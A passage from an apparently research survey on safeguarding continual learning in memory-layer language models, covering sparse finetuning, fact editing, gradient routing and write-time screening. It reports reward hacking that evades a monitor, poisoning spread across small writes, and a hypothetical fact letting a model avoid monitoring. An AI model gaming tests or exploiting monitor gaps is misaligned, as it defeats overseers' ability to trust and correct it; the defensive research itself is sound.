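|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 13.15 | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory, TF-IDF rule | 34.6% | 12.77 | 25.5% |
| Sparse memory, KL rule | 36.9% | 12.72 | 25.2% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.47 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.91 | 16.3% |

Sparse memory finetuning forgot far less than the other methods, but it also learned less. With the KL rule, it gained 2.5 points on the exam, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. With the original TF-IDF rule, it gained almost nothing, so little forgetting is to be expected. When Gupta and colleagues also let training adjust how strongly each memory layer contributes, the gain rose to 2.5 points with TF-IDF and 3.4 with KL, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 1.1 and 3.3 points, respectively.

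Gupta and colleagues do not report a LoRA run that stopped after gaining 2.5 points, so the comparison doesn't show whether LoRA would have forgotten as little at that stage. They describe the work as in progress and acknowledge that they have not separated the effect of sparse updates from that of the preparatory training on conversations. They also report that each step changed about 1.4 million numbers, 3% of the value table in each layer, but that training could change all 44 million over the whole run.

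### Penalising changes to widely read n-grams

In an n-gram memory, a developer can count phrases in a corpus to estimate how many texts trigger a read from a slot. EngramEdit, Cai and colleagues' method for editing facts, uses these counts to penalize some changes more than others, whereas sparse memory finetuning either allows or forbids each change.

Suppose the developer wants to change Alex's employer from Lab M to Lab N. EngramEdit first has the model write four other phrasings of the request, because each may read different n-grams. It then searches for one vector $\delta$ that makes the model answer "Lab N" under all the phrasings when added to the memory's output at the end of Alex's name. This vector is only a target. The last step is to find changes to the stored n-gram vectors that add up to it, which EngramEdit does for a whole batch of edits at once by minimising

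$$\|AU - D\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \|u_j\|^2$$

Each row of $D$ holds the target vector for one phrasing. The matrix $A$ records which n-grams each phrasing reads. Row $u_j$ of $U$ is the change to n-gram $j$. The first term is small when the changes produce vectors close to the targets. The second term penalizes each change with weight $\lambda_j$, which is higher for short and common n-grams.

In Cai and colleagues' settings, $\lambda_j$ is about 0.86 for the most common two-token phrases and 0.06 for rare four-token ones. If a request reads one n-gram of each kind, and no other request shares them, more than 93% of the change goes to the rare one. The common phrase still changes a little, whereas a hard cutoff could leave it untouched. Edits that share an n-gram can conflict, so it matters that the method solves for all of them together. When Cai and colleagues solved for each phrasing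 separately, success on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, fell from 97.3% to 57.4%.

EngramEdit was tested on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a 68.5-billion-parameter model with nearly half of its parameters in n-gram tables. After 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, the model preferred the new answer on 99.5% of the edited prompts and on 97.0% of paraphrases not used in the editing. On questions about other subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, it scored 85.2%, compared with 86.8% before editing. MoEEdit, which edits feed-forward weights instead, reached 99.1% on edited prompts but only 67.1% on paraphrases and 63.5% on the other subjects. After 5,000 edits, the model edited with EngramEdit kept over 96% of its original average score on six general language tasks.

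The edited model could also reason with the new facts to some extent. On questions that combine two facts, it answered 9.5% correctly when it had to reply at once and 36.9% when it could write out its reasoning, roughly three times the best rival's score. Cai and colleagues suggest that writing out an intermediate name makes the model read the n-grams that hold the next fact. That would also explain why Li's personalised models did so badly at combining facts that shared no wording.

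The penalty seems to contribute little to these scores. Removing the part of it that depends on length and frequency lowered success on edited prompts from 99.5% to 98.8%, and the score on other subjects from 85.2% to 84.7%. Directly fine-tuning the n-grams at the end of each subject's name, with no penalty, also scored 85.2% on other subjects, though it did much worse on paraphrases. The choice of n-grams to edit mattered far more than the penalty. Allowing changes to the vectors for single tokens, which occur in all sorts of text, cut the score on other subjects to 74.6%.

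Cai and colleagues prove that, when a model simply adds its n-gram vectors together, a penalty weighted by how often inputs read each vector limits the average squared change in the memory's output on unrelated inputs. This is a weak safety guarantee because requests for help with a dangerous act are a tiny fraction of all inputs, so a large change on those requests would hardly affect the average. The scores also come from a design that differs from the models DeepSeek and Qwen have released, which pass the vectors through a gate. Cai and colleagues work out how to extend the method to gated memory but test the method only on LongCat.

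EngramEdit leaves the model's original tables unchanged and stores each change as a separate vector under the exact n-gram it belongs to. This design is worth copying because it prevents two edited phrases from colliding in a shared row and lets the developer remove all the changes without restoring a saved table.

### Training unwanted content into a removable region

The rules so far choose among the slots that the model already reads when it processes a text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a technique that instead uses a label on the text to choose where the model learns it. The developer sets aside part of a network, lets only that part learn from examples with a certain label, and deletes that part after training. The whole network still makes the predictions, so the reserved part learns to supply whatever the rest lacks for those examples.

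Routing has an advantage over discarding the labelled examples when the labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to deal with stories about forests and trees. When they had labelled only some of those stories, routing removed more of the ability than discarding the labelled ones did. The likely cause, which they call absorption, is that once the reserved region has learned features that help with forest stories, those features also help with the unlabelled ones, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. Routing also made the model worse at ordinary stories.

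Later work reduced that cost and tried larger models:

- Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Their version needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. Someone trying to restore the biology by fine-tuning needed 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.
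- Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp a removable module each, so that one model could serve users with different permissions. In a separate series of models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module closely matched never having trained on its subject.

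Both of these projects removed knowledge, whereas *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removed a behavior and kept the original model frozen throughout. This makes it the most relevant experiment for a continual learner. The behavior was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by means its developer did not intend.

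Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to solve arithmetic puzzles by completing a short program. The model also returned the test that checked its answer, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. An automatic monitor caught one kind of cheating, in which the new test passed trivially, and missed the others. When training penalised what the monitor caught, the model stopped using that trick and learned another that the monitor could not detect, which it used on about 26% of attempts.

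Ward and colleagues' own method, GRAFT, adds two small sets of neurons to each feed-forward layer. Attempts that the monitor flags train only the "forget" set, while all other attempts train both. The model still receives its full reward for cheating, so hiding the cheating earns it nothing extra. Before the forget set was deleted, the model cheated in the trivial way on up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the set brought cheating of every kind almost to zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When Ward and colleagues instead trained both sets on all attempts and then deleted one, the model cheated on about 22% of attempts, so most of the reduction came from training only the forget set on flagged attempts.

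They also report three ways the method can fail. If the model starts to cheat every time, it produces no honest solutions for the other set to learn from. Useful skills can end up in the forget set and be lost with it. Undetected cheating remains if what the forget set learns from detected cheating doesn't carry over to it. In a trial where the prompt explicitly asked for cheating, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the method cheated on none of 99 tasks, while the untrained model cheated on roughly 30%. Without such a prompt, models trained with most methods rarely cheated, and the results were less clear. Each method had only one training run.

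None of these experiments used memory layers, and applying the idea to a table of slots would not be simple. In a trained-key layer with frozen keys, the query determines which slots the model reads for a text, so a developer cannot put doubtful material in unused slots and expect the model to read it from there. N-gram memory looks easier, because EngramEdit already keeps its changes apart from the original rows. A developer could keep two sets of changes, one for vetted material and one for material that a monitor has flagged, train with both switched on and release the model with only the first. Whether absorption would work there is unknown. Two phrasings of the same bad lesson may share no n-grams, and if only one were flagged, the flagged set would not absorb what the model learned from the other.

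### What a specificity score leaves out

TF-IDF, the KL score and EngramEdit's penalty all estimate how specific a slot is to the new material. None of them tests whether that material is a fact. Gradient routing uses a label for the content, which has to come from outside the method.

A disposition that passes the selection rule is easy to construct. CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, for example, learned to give way when users said they were security professionals. A batch of those conversations is full of terms for particular exploits and tools, which are rare in general web text. The slots for these terms would be frequent in the batch and almost absent from the background, like slot B, so the program would train them. The gradient then writes into them whatever makes the recorded replies more likely, which includes complying with the requests if the replies did.

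Conversely, some facts do not pass, because the rule depends only on how rarely a sentence's slots are used, not on whether the sentence is a fact. When a country gets a new president, the slots that respond to "the president" are ones the model reads for a great deal of text, so the rule protects them from change, however true and important the news is. The model may still learn the name through rarer slots.

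Slot-selection rules also don't check whether the new content is true. A typical CounterFact edit changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and EngramEdit's 99.5% success rate measures how often it gets a model to state false claims like this. Cai and colleagues therefore advise verifying updates, restricting who may make them and auditing their effects, all of which happen outside the rule.

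The rules should still offer some protection against broad changes of character, because they steer writes away from the widely read slots that a general habit would need. That protection is weaker when the background consists of web pages. Slots that respond to features of conversation, such as a user objecting to a refusal, may rarely be active in web text but be active in a large share of an assistant's work. The rule would then classify those slots as specific to the batch and select them for training, although they are among the ones a developer would most want to protect.

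Lin and colleagues present facts as a first test of the method, not as a limit on what models should learn with it. They hope that models will eventually use sparse updates to learn from mistakes and feedback and to get better at coding.

### A background corpus that includes refusals

One remedy is to add background conversations in which the model refuses dangerous requests, admits that it doesn't know something or disagrees with a user, so that the rule would treat the slots behind those replies as already in use. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of this on memory slots. Gupta and colleagues came closest, since their background was 2,000 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with an assistant, but they did not measure safety behaviour.

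Judging by the formula, mixing some refusals into the background batches would probably not be enough to protect the slots that refusals depend on. Suppose slot B helps the model refuse requests about one particular poison, and safety conversations replace 100 of the 1,000 background batches. If 5 of those 100 read slot B, in addition to the 2 batches that already did, its score falls from 0.035 to 0.029, and the program would probably still train it. Even if 80 of them read it, the score falls only to about 0.015, which may or may not be low enough. TF-IDF protects a slot according to how many batches use it, but the importance of a refusal has little to do with how often it comes up. Lin and colleagues noticed the same weakness with NaturalQuestions, where less was at stake.

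A stricter rule would forbid changes to any slot that the model reads during a set of safety conversations. The model's computation on those conversations would remain identical after every write, which is a stronger assurance than any test score. But a thousand conversations of 500 tokens, at 128 reads per token, make 64 million reads on a table of a million slots. Unless those reads are very concentrated, few slots would remain for learning. A dangerous request in unfamiliar wording could also read slots that none of the thousand conversations had read.

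Experiments on ordinary weights give some idea of what to expect. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) starts with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that has learned to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning it with LoRA on harmless mathematics problems raised its rate of harmful answers to 66.0%. The method closest to using a safety-relevant background corpus was elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how much each weight matters to the safety data and penalises changes to the important ones. It reduced the rate only to 44.8%. It did better with other training data, but after training on code it left the model much worse at programming than ordinary fine-tuning did.

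Rehearsal worked far better. When Alssum and colleagues mixed 250 stored refusals into the training data and penalised the model for departing from its original outputs on them, the rate of harmful answers fell to 0.5%. When a tenth of the training data was deliberately harmful, the rate was 2.3%, compared with 76.7% without protection. Rehearsal also made the model too cautious. In the second setting, it refused 14.4% of requests that only sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

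These figures may not carry over to memory layers. A penalty still lets an important weight change, whereas a slot-selection rule can exclude a slot completely, so protecting slots might work better than protecting weights did. But the results suggest that identifying the parameters that matter for safety is harder than checking the behaviour itself during training. A developer could do both, by selecting slots against a background that includes refusals and rehearsing refusals while training those slots.

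Rehearsal would, however, write safety behaviour into the slots, so they would no longer hold only facts. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a system that deliberately stores safety behaviour in memory. It inherits a persistent safety memory, which its developers trained on safe responses to harmful requests and helpful responses to harmless ones while the backbone stayed frozen. That memory is a set of learned states in a recurrent model, not a table of slots, but it still makes the writable part of the model responsible for some of its good behaviour. A developer who took this approach would have to protect that memory from later writes.

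A first test of the background idea would be easy to run, because Gupta and colleagues' model has only half a billion parameters and their code is public. Someone could train it on the same medical questions with web text as the background, then with refusals added, then with every slot that the refusals read excluded, and count the harmful requests it answers after each run.

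## How can a write be screened before it is made?

Slot-selection rules don't check whether the material is true or what it teaches. A write-time gate can check this before any slot changes; it is unrelated to the gates inside memory layers. It can examine the source text, the model's internal response to the text, or the change that training on the text would make to the slots. Text takes the least work to examine, and a person can check the verdict, but text that looks harmless can teach a model bad habits. The proposed change is closer to what the model will do, but it consists of numbers rather than readable text, and the developer has to run the training before examining it.

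### Admitting only checkable statements

A developer who wanted the slots to hold only facts might use a language model as a text gate. The model would split each incoming document into single statements, then decide whether each one can be checked against evidence and comes from an approved source, such as a reference work or the company's own records. It would put the statements that pass into plain wording, and the memory layer would train only on these rewritten versions, because training on the original document would also teach its tone and layout.

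The gate admits "Alex works at Lab N" if the lab's staff page confirms it, and rejects a stranger's demand that the assistant stop refusing. A lot of ordinary material, such as advice, is harder to sort. A hospital's guidelines may tell staff to call a surgeon when a patient develops a fever after an operation. The gate could rewrite this as a statement about what the guidelines require, which anyone with a copy can check, and an assistant that learned it should presumably act on it. But the same rewriting works on bad advice, since "The sales manual tells staff to play down side effects" might accurately describe a real manual.

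Reported opinions are similarly hard to screen. A statement such as "Most users in the survey found refusals annoying" can be true and come from a reputable pollster. The gate can require writes to keep the attribution, but a model that trains on a thousand accurate reports of one side's opinions may still come to lean toward that side.

An instruction can also be phrased as a fact. The gate should reject "Good assistants don't argue with customers", since evidence can't settle what makes an assistant good. But "Assistants at this company don't argue with customers" can be checked and may be confirmed by the company's records, even though it is still an instruction to a model deployed there.

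Facts about the model itself are probably the hardest to screen. For example, "The monitor does not read messages in Welsh" is precise and checkable, and it may come from the developer's own documentation, which would surely be on the approved list. But the model could use this fact to avoid oversight. A developer could block every statement about the model, its training and its monitors, but then the model couldn't learn, for example, that it has been given a new tool. Even a gate that sorted all these cases correctly would still be checking accuracy, and accurate text can shift behaviour too.

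### What content filters miss

Developers already filter training data for harmful content, and the same filters could also screen writes before they are made. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested two of these filters on data that looks harmless. They chose 12 recent events for which the model Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true outcome, and built training sets of questions and answers that asserted a false one. They generated one version of each set by telling a model to state the false outcome and never admit that it was false, and the other with a prompt describing a world in which that outcome was true. They removed the prompts before training, so only the questions and answers remained.

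Training on such data could make the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and the version written under orders did more damage for 11 of the 12 facts. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact set, and GPT-4o, which scored the examples for harm, flagged at most 1.2%. But both filters flagged between 76% and 99% of overtly bad medical and financial advice.

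This is an argument for checking statements against sources instead of scanning them for harm, because a gate that compared these claims with a reliable news archive should have caught them. But the archive would have to be up to date, since a continual learner needs to learn about recent events in particular.

### Telling a memory what to learn

Another approach leaves the document as it is and tells the memory what to take from it. Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026), in *Tell Me What To Learn*, give the example of a medical practice whose assistant studies old calls between nurses and patients. The doctors want it to learn when nurses passed a patient on to a doctor, but not the outdated treatment rules that come up in the same calls. In their system, each document $D_t$ arrives with an instruction $I_t$ in ordinary English, and the update rule is

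$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, I_t, D_t)$$

where $M_{t-1}$ is the memory before the update and $M_t$ the memory after it. Earlier systems of this kind have no $I_t$, so they learn from every document in the same way.

The language model itself serves as $U$. It takes the instruction and the document as input, and the system stores the model's last 256 vectors at each layer. When a user later asks a question, the system places stored vectors before each layer's ordinary input, where the model can attend to them. Bennett and colleagues started from MemoryLLM, a version of Llama 3 that already stored documents this way, and trained it to store what the instruction specified.

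This memory differs from a sparse slot table. Each write produces a new block of vectors, which overwrites randomly chosen older ones unless the system moves those to a long-term store. The model computes the vectors by reading, with no gradient step during the write. The backbone must already be able to follow the instruction, so a developer would have to train this ability before freezing the backbone. Whether an instruction could similarly steer training on a slot table is an open question.

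Their main test uses CounterFact's deliberately false facts, so a model that gives the new answer must have learned it from the document. Bennett and colleagues sorted about 21,500 facts into 16 categories and put three to eight facts from different categories into each document. One document might state that Angola is in Antarctica and that Lady Gaga plays the violin. They then paired it with one of three kinds of instruction:

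- A fact instruction tells the model to learn the facts in one category and ignore the others.
- A format instruction tells it to adopt the document's layout in all later answers and ignore its facts.
- A refusal instruction tells it to learn everything except one category, and to reply "Sorry" to questions about that category.

The training data excluded four categories to test whether the model could follow instructions it had not been trained on. Those categories supplied more than half of the facts in the test set.

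| System | Learned wanted facts | Left unwanted facts alone | Adopted wanted format | Refused when it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryLLM, without the new training | 81.8% | 19.2% | 0% | under 1% |
| Llama 3 writing text notes | 70.0% | 84.7% | 0% | 71.3% |
| Instruction-conditioned memory | 95.8% | 77.4% | 67.4% | 98.1% |

The second column shows what Bennett and colleagues call selectivity, the share of unwanted facts for which the model still gave the original, true answer. Failing to give that answer does not always mean that the model absorbed the false fact, since it may never have known the true one.

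The system that writes notes is a text gate much like the one described earlier. An ordinary Llama 3 model marks each statement in the document as one to keep, drop or refuse, then writes a note containing only what the instruction permits. The memory stores only the notes. Even after Bennett and colleagues improved the model's prompt, the notes lacked about 8% of the facts they later asked about, although the documents were short bulleted lists. Newer models would presumably do better, but separating facts about languages from facts about companies is easier than separating facts from disguised instructions.

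Putting the documents and instructions into the prompt and relying on the model to ignore unwanted facts works much less well. Llama 3 then ignored only 22.0% of them, and the larger Qwen3-14B ignored 2.7%. When Bennett and colleagues trained the model only to read selectively from its memory, and not to write selectively, nearly all the improvement disappeared. Both results favour screening when the model writes to memory.

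Combined instructions were harder for the model. When told to learn one category and refuse another, it learned all the wanted facts, but selectivity was only 51.1% and it gave only 75.2% of the refusals it should have. Every category had appeared in training, and only the combinations were new. A realistic policy for a facts-only memory would need many more than two clauses.

The success with formats and refusals is a warning for anyone hoping to keep dispositions out of memory, because the same mechanism stored a false fact about Angola, a habit of answering in a certain layout and a habit of saying "Sorry", depending on the instruction. Whoever writes the instructions therefore controls part of the model's behaviour. Bennett and colleagues also let a second language model write them, in a test where the memory had to store users' preferences on one topic but not on others. With those instructions,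 the answer chosen fitted the user 92.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% when people wrote the instructions. But when the second model's prompt was vague, it tended to write instructions to remember everything.

### Measuring the model's internal response

Some of what a text teaches a model may be easier to detect inside the model than in the text. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, introduced a way to look for it. A persona vector is a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method can extract one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait.

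The extraction compares the model with itself. One set of prompts tells it to show the trait, an opposite set tells it not to, and the model receives the same questions under both. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), which tracks similar directions while a model trains, uses five prompts on each side and 30 questions, giving 150 recorded states per side. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

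$$v = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\|\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}\|}$$

To screen a training example before using it, Chen and colleagues ask how much further along $v$ it lies than what the model would have said anyway. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write this score as

$$I(x, y) = v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply in the training data, $y'$ the model's own reply, and $a$ the model's internal state for each pair. Suppose $v$ stands for flattery, the reply in the data scores 3.0 and the model's own reply scores 1.2. The difference of 1.8 suggests that training on the example would make the model more flattering. If its own reply also scored 3.0, the difference would be zero, because the example would teach it nothing new in that respect. In the original work, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe it, the distance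 that fine-tuning moved a model along a vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model then showed.

Kowal and colleagues tested the score as a filter. They fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on sets that were half harmless examples and half bad ones, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the fine-tuned models substantially less "evil", according to another model that judged their answers. Training on only the highest-scoring 10 to 20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole set. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, so a million would take about 39 hours on the same hardware. A method that estimates each example's effect from gradients would take 13 days.

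Their most practical result comes from the OpenAssistant conversations, about 2 to 3% of which are toxic. Training on all the English ones raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that a simplified version of the filter ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well. However, instruction-following examples are highly repetitive. A gate that discarded 95% of a stream of facts would lose most of them.

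The filter can fail badly at identifying harmful data. On mathematics problems with wrong solutions, the simplified version sometimes found none of the harmful examples, presumably because a mathematical error shows no obvious sign of a trait such as evil. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a similar problem with their false facts. Both versions of each false set scored higher than a matched true set on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the vectors detected the falsehood. But the two versions scored about the same, although one did more damage than the other. The vectors also cover only the traits that the developer thought to include.

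A high detection score also doesn't show that a vector tracks the right thing. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), researchers deliberately built detectors that relied on accidental correlations, and these were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. A flattery detector, for example, might be responding to exclamation marks. Traits can also pass from one model to another through training data that has no visible connection to them, a process called subliminal learning. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports no validated screen that finds such traits in a real model's training data before training without knowing which trait to look for. This matters for memory layers because Lin's method and EngramEdit both train on paraphrases written by a language model.

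*From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes a test that can give some indication of a training set's likely effect without training on it. The test averages the internal features that the set produces, adds that average to the model's internal state while the model answers test questions, and checks whether unwanted behaviour becomes more likely. It does not need a vector for each trait, but the developer still has to choose the test questions.

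In a continual learner, the comparison with the model's own reply $y'$ can miss gradual drift if the current model supplies $y'$. Each time the model becomes slightly more flattering, the next slightly more flattering example looks normal. The developer should therefore compute $y'$ with the slots as they were at release. This is easy when the backbone is frozen, because the developer only needs to have kept the old table.

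### Limiting the size of a change

A gate can also let training run on a copy of the slots and examine the result before applying it. The simplest check is how large the change is. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found that examples with large gradients, which produce large changes, eroded a model's safety behaviour more than examples with moderate gradients. They therefore choose training examples by gradient size. In a facts-only memory, this could exclude surprising but true news, which will often produce a large gradient too.

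A cap on how far each value may move gives a firmer limit. Because the weights $s_i$ in a lookup are positive and add up to one, if the query and the keys stay the same and no value has moved further than $\varepsilon$, the change in the output for one query satisfies

$$\|\Delta y\| = \Big\|\sum_i s_i\, \Delta V_i\Big\| \le \sum_i s_i\, \|\Delta V_i\| \le \varepsilon$$

When the layer adds together the results of four queries per token, the limit is $4\varepsilon$. This limit holds for any text and any number of changed slots, so it bounds the distance, which a slot budget does not.

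The cap has to apply to a slot's total distance from its value at release. If a thousand writes each move a slot by 0.01 in the same direction, a limit of 0.05 per write would allow them all, and the slot would end up 10 units from its release value. A cap of 0.1 on the total distance would stop it after the tenth write.

A small change in the memory's output can still cause a large change in behaviour, because later layers can amplify it. Hou and Wang's tiny vectors changed some medical answers, and a cap tight enough to rule out such effects might also prevent learning.

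### Certified regions

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) sets limits on parameters by their effect on behaviour instead of choosing a distance. The method looks for a region around the current model in which every parameter setting provably meets a stated requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. In its simplest form, the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter.

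To certify a box of parameter settings, the method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, the product lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the next layer takes that range as its input. The final ranges give an upper limit on the error that any setting in the box could produce on a given test example. An optimiser enlarges the box while trying to keep the average of these limits within the requirement, and a final check certifies the result. The developer can then train on any data, moving each parameter that leaves the box back to the nearest edge.

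The guarantee makes no assumption about the new data, which could even come from an attacker. It does depend on the test examples being a fair sample. If the error lies between 0 and 1, the developer has $N$ test examples and wants the guarantee to fail with probability at most $\beta$, the measured worst case must beat the requirement by a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

Suppose we require, with 99% confidence, that a model comply with at most 10% of dangerous requests. With 1,000 test requests, the margin is about 4.8 percentage points, so the worst-case compliance rate over the box must be at most 5.2% on the test set. With 10,000 requests, the margin shrinks to 1.5 points. The developer chooses the distribution, so the test can consist entirely of dangerous requests, whereas the EngramEdit proof averages over all inputs. But the certificate doesn't cover requests unlike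 those in the sample, and attackers look for unusual wordings.

The experiments are much simpler than certifying that a language model refuses requests. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a small network that reads handwritten digits, the last layer of an image classifier, and single-layer classifiers that detect hate speech or sentiment from the outputs of frozen language models. In each case the output is one of a few labels, whereas a refusal is a whole generated reply. The ranges also become looser as a network gets deeper and wider, until the early layers can hardly change. A safe box can also prevent a network from learning a new task well. In one test with digits, a network confined to its box reached only 20% accuracy on a second task. This rose to 73% when the researchers used sample data from that task to decide which parameters needed room to change.

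Memory values seem relatively well suited to certification, since the layer's output is a plain weighted sum of them. But in Lin's model the memory layer sits in the twelfth of 22 blocks, so the ranges would still have to pass through ten more blocks of attention and feed-forward layers, and would probably be too wide by the end to certify anything useful. A memory layer near the end of the network would be easier to certify.

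### When almost every write is harmless

Even a very accurate gate makes most of its accusations wrongly if harmful writes are rare. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 candidate writes, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its gate catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It blocks 990 harmful writes and lets 10 through. It also blocks 1% of the 999,000 good writes, which is 9,990. The share of flags that are right is

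$$\frac{990}{990 + 9{,}990} \approx 9\%$$

Reviewing all 10,980 flagged writes at two minutes each would take 366 hours, and one in eleven would be harmful. Even if the gate caught every harmful write, only about 9% of flagged writes would be harmful, because catching more of them doesn't reduce the number of good writes flagged by mistake. For half the flags to be right, the gate would have to flag only about one good write in a thousand.

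A system could block a write only when two gates both flag it. If each gate had the same error rates and they made their mistakes independently, they would wrongly block only about 100 good writes, and about 91% of their joint flags would be right, but they would let through 20 harmful writes instead of 10. Their mistakes are probably not independent, though, because two classifiers that read the same text will tend to misjudge the same sentences. A text classifier and a check on the model's internal state might share fewer mistakes.

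The 99% is also optimistic. If all 1,000 harmful writes resembled the false facts of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, Llama Guard would catch at most 22 of them. A miss also does more harm here than in an ordinary chat filter, where it affects one conversation. A harmful write stays in the table and can affect every later user whose text triggers a read of that slot.

### Harmful material that arrives in pieces

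All of these figures come from classifying each write as harmful or harmless by itself. They therefore don't address the objection in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* that an attacker could feed in harmful examples one at a time. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model can filter the whole dataset before training starts, but the gate on a learner that updates after every conversation doesn't have the whole dataset to check. The problem can arise even without an attacker, as with CodeBot, where a gate checking any single conversation would have had little reason to block it.

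A model doesn't have to learn from a conversation as soon as it ends. The same post describes a system that withholds each weight update until a monitor has approved the model's output, with little expected loss of capability. A developer could go further and hold all candidate writes in a queue for a day, then judge them together. The gate could then detect that 400 unrelated users had all made the same point about refusals, or that most of the day's statements on some subject came from one source.

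The developer could also train a copy of the slots on the whole batch and run behavioural tests on it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think standard benchmarks would catch the misalignment they produced because it was so broad, even though the data filters missed it. They recommend checking whether a model believes a new fact as well as whether it can state it, because the models that still represented the old fact as true became the most misaligned. Misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts would be much harder to catch.

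When a batch fails, the developer has to find the cause. Discarding every failed batch would waste most of the data, because if one write in a thousand is harmful, about 63% of batches of a thousand would contain at least one harmful write. If a single write caused the failure, the developer can split the batch in half, test each half, and repeat with the half that fails, which finds the write in about ten rounds. This search can fail when the harm comes from a combination of writes, as in the objection, because both halves may pass even though the whole batch fails. Checking combinations directly would mean testing 499,500 pairs for a batch of a thousand, plus any larger groups.

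Attackers can also spread their material over more days than the queue covers. To catch this, the gate would need to compare each candidate table with the table at release, and recheck the material it has already admitted together with the new material. A longer queue catches slower attacks but keeps the model out of date for longer. The model could read the waiting material in its prompt, but that material would then influence its answers before the gate had approved it.

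## Can accurate facts still change how a model behaves?

Even if a write-time gate admitted every true, well-sourced statement and nothing else, the model's behavior could still change. A new fact can change which actions serve the model's existing goals, and a collection of facts can lead the model to infer what sort of character it is supposed to be. Text that another model wrote can also pass on traits that no reader would find in it. If these effects are strong, a facts-only rule protects much less than it seems to.

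### New beliefs and unchanged goals

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, points out that accurate facts can change how people behave. A child who finds out that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian. The child presumably cared about animals before, and only the fact was new. Herd expects the same of AI agents that remember what they learn. Most new beliefs will just make them better at their work, but a few will change what they think their goals require.

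CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, can serve as a worked case. It helps with a security request if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, and it counts helping an honest user as a gain of 1 and helping a criminal as a loss of 10. If it believes that 20% of the people who ask are criminals, the value of helping is

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1.2$$

and it refuses. Then the gate admits a sound survey which found that only 2% are criminals. The value of helping becomes 0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78, and CodeBot helps. The tipping point is one criminal in eleven, or about 9%. CodeBot still weighs honest users and criminals exactly as it did at release, but a safety test from that day no longer describes what it does.

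Arguably nothing has gone wrong here. A developer who wants CodeBot to weigh benefits against harms should want it to use the best estimate available. But the estimate can become false because the model acts on it. Once people learn that CodeBot helps anyone who claims to be a security professional, more criminals will make that claim, and their share of the people making it may pass 9% while the slots still hold the old figure. The developer could instead give CodeBot a flat rule that no survey can outweigh, such as never writing working attack code, but it would then refuse many honest users.

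Flat rules depend on beliefs too, because the model has to decide what their words cover. Herd imagines an agent with the values of being helpful, harmless and honest to people. If it concludes that "people" includes some animals or AIs, it will apply those values very differently. A gate should reject that conclusion, since no source can settle it, but accurate reports of court rulings or of research on animal minds might lead the agent to it anyway. Herd would like to block beliefs that shift a model's values but doubts that anyone can neatly separate them from useful ones. He offers no experiments, but notes that researchers could already test the argument on simple agents in text-based environments.

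A fact in a memory layer affects a decision only if the model uses it, which may limit the problem. Li's personalised models were poor at combining stored facts, and the model that Cai and colleagues edited combined stored facts much better when it could write out its reasoning. Assistants that reason at length before acting are therefore probably the most exposed.

### Inferring a character from facts

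In out-of-context reasoning, a model answers using information that it has inferred from its training documents and that is not in its prompt. For example, a model trained on many descriptions of a chatbot that always answers in German might answer in German when asked to play that chatbot, even though it has never seen one of the chatbot's replies. Hu, Wright and colleagues trace this work to 2023 in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Early studies mostly used narrow tasks, such as working out where places are from the distances between them. Meinke and Evans then found that plain statements in training documents could shift a model's behaviour in the direction the statements implied.

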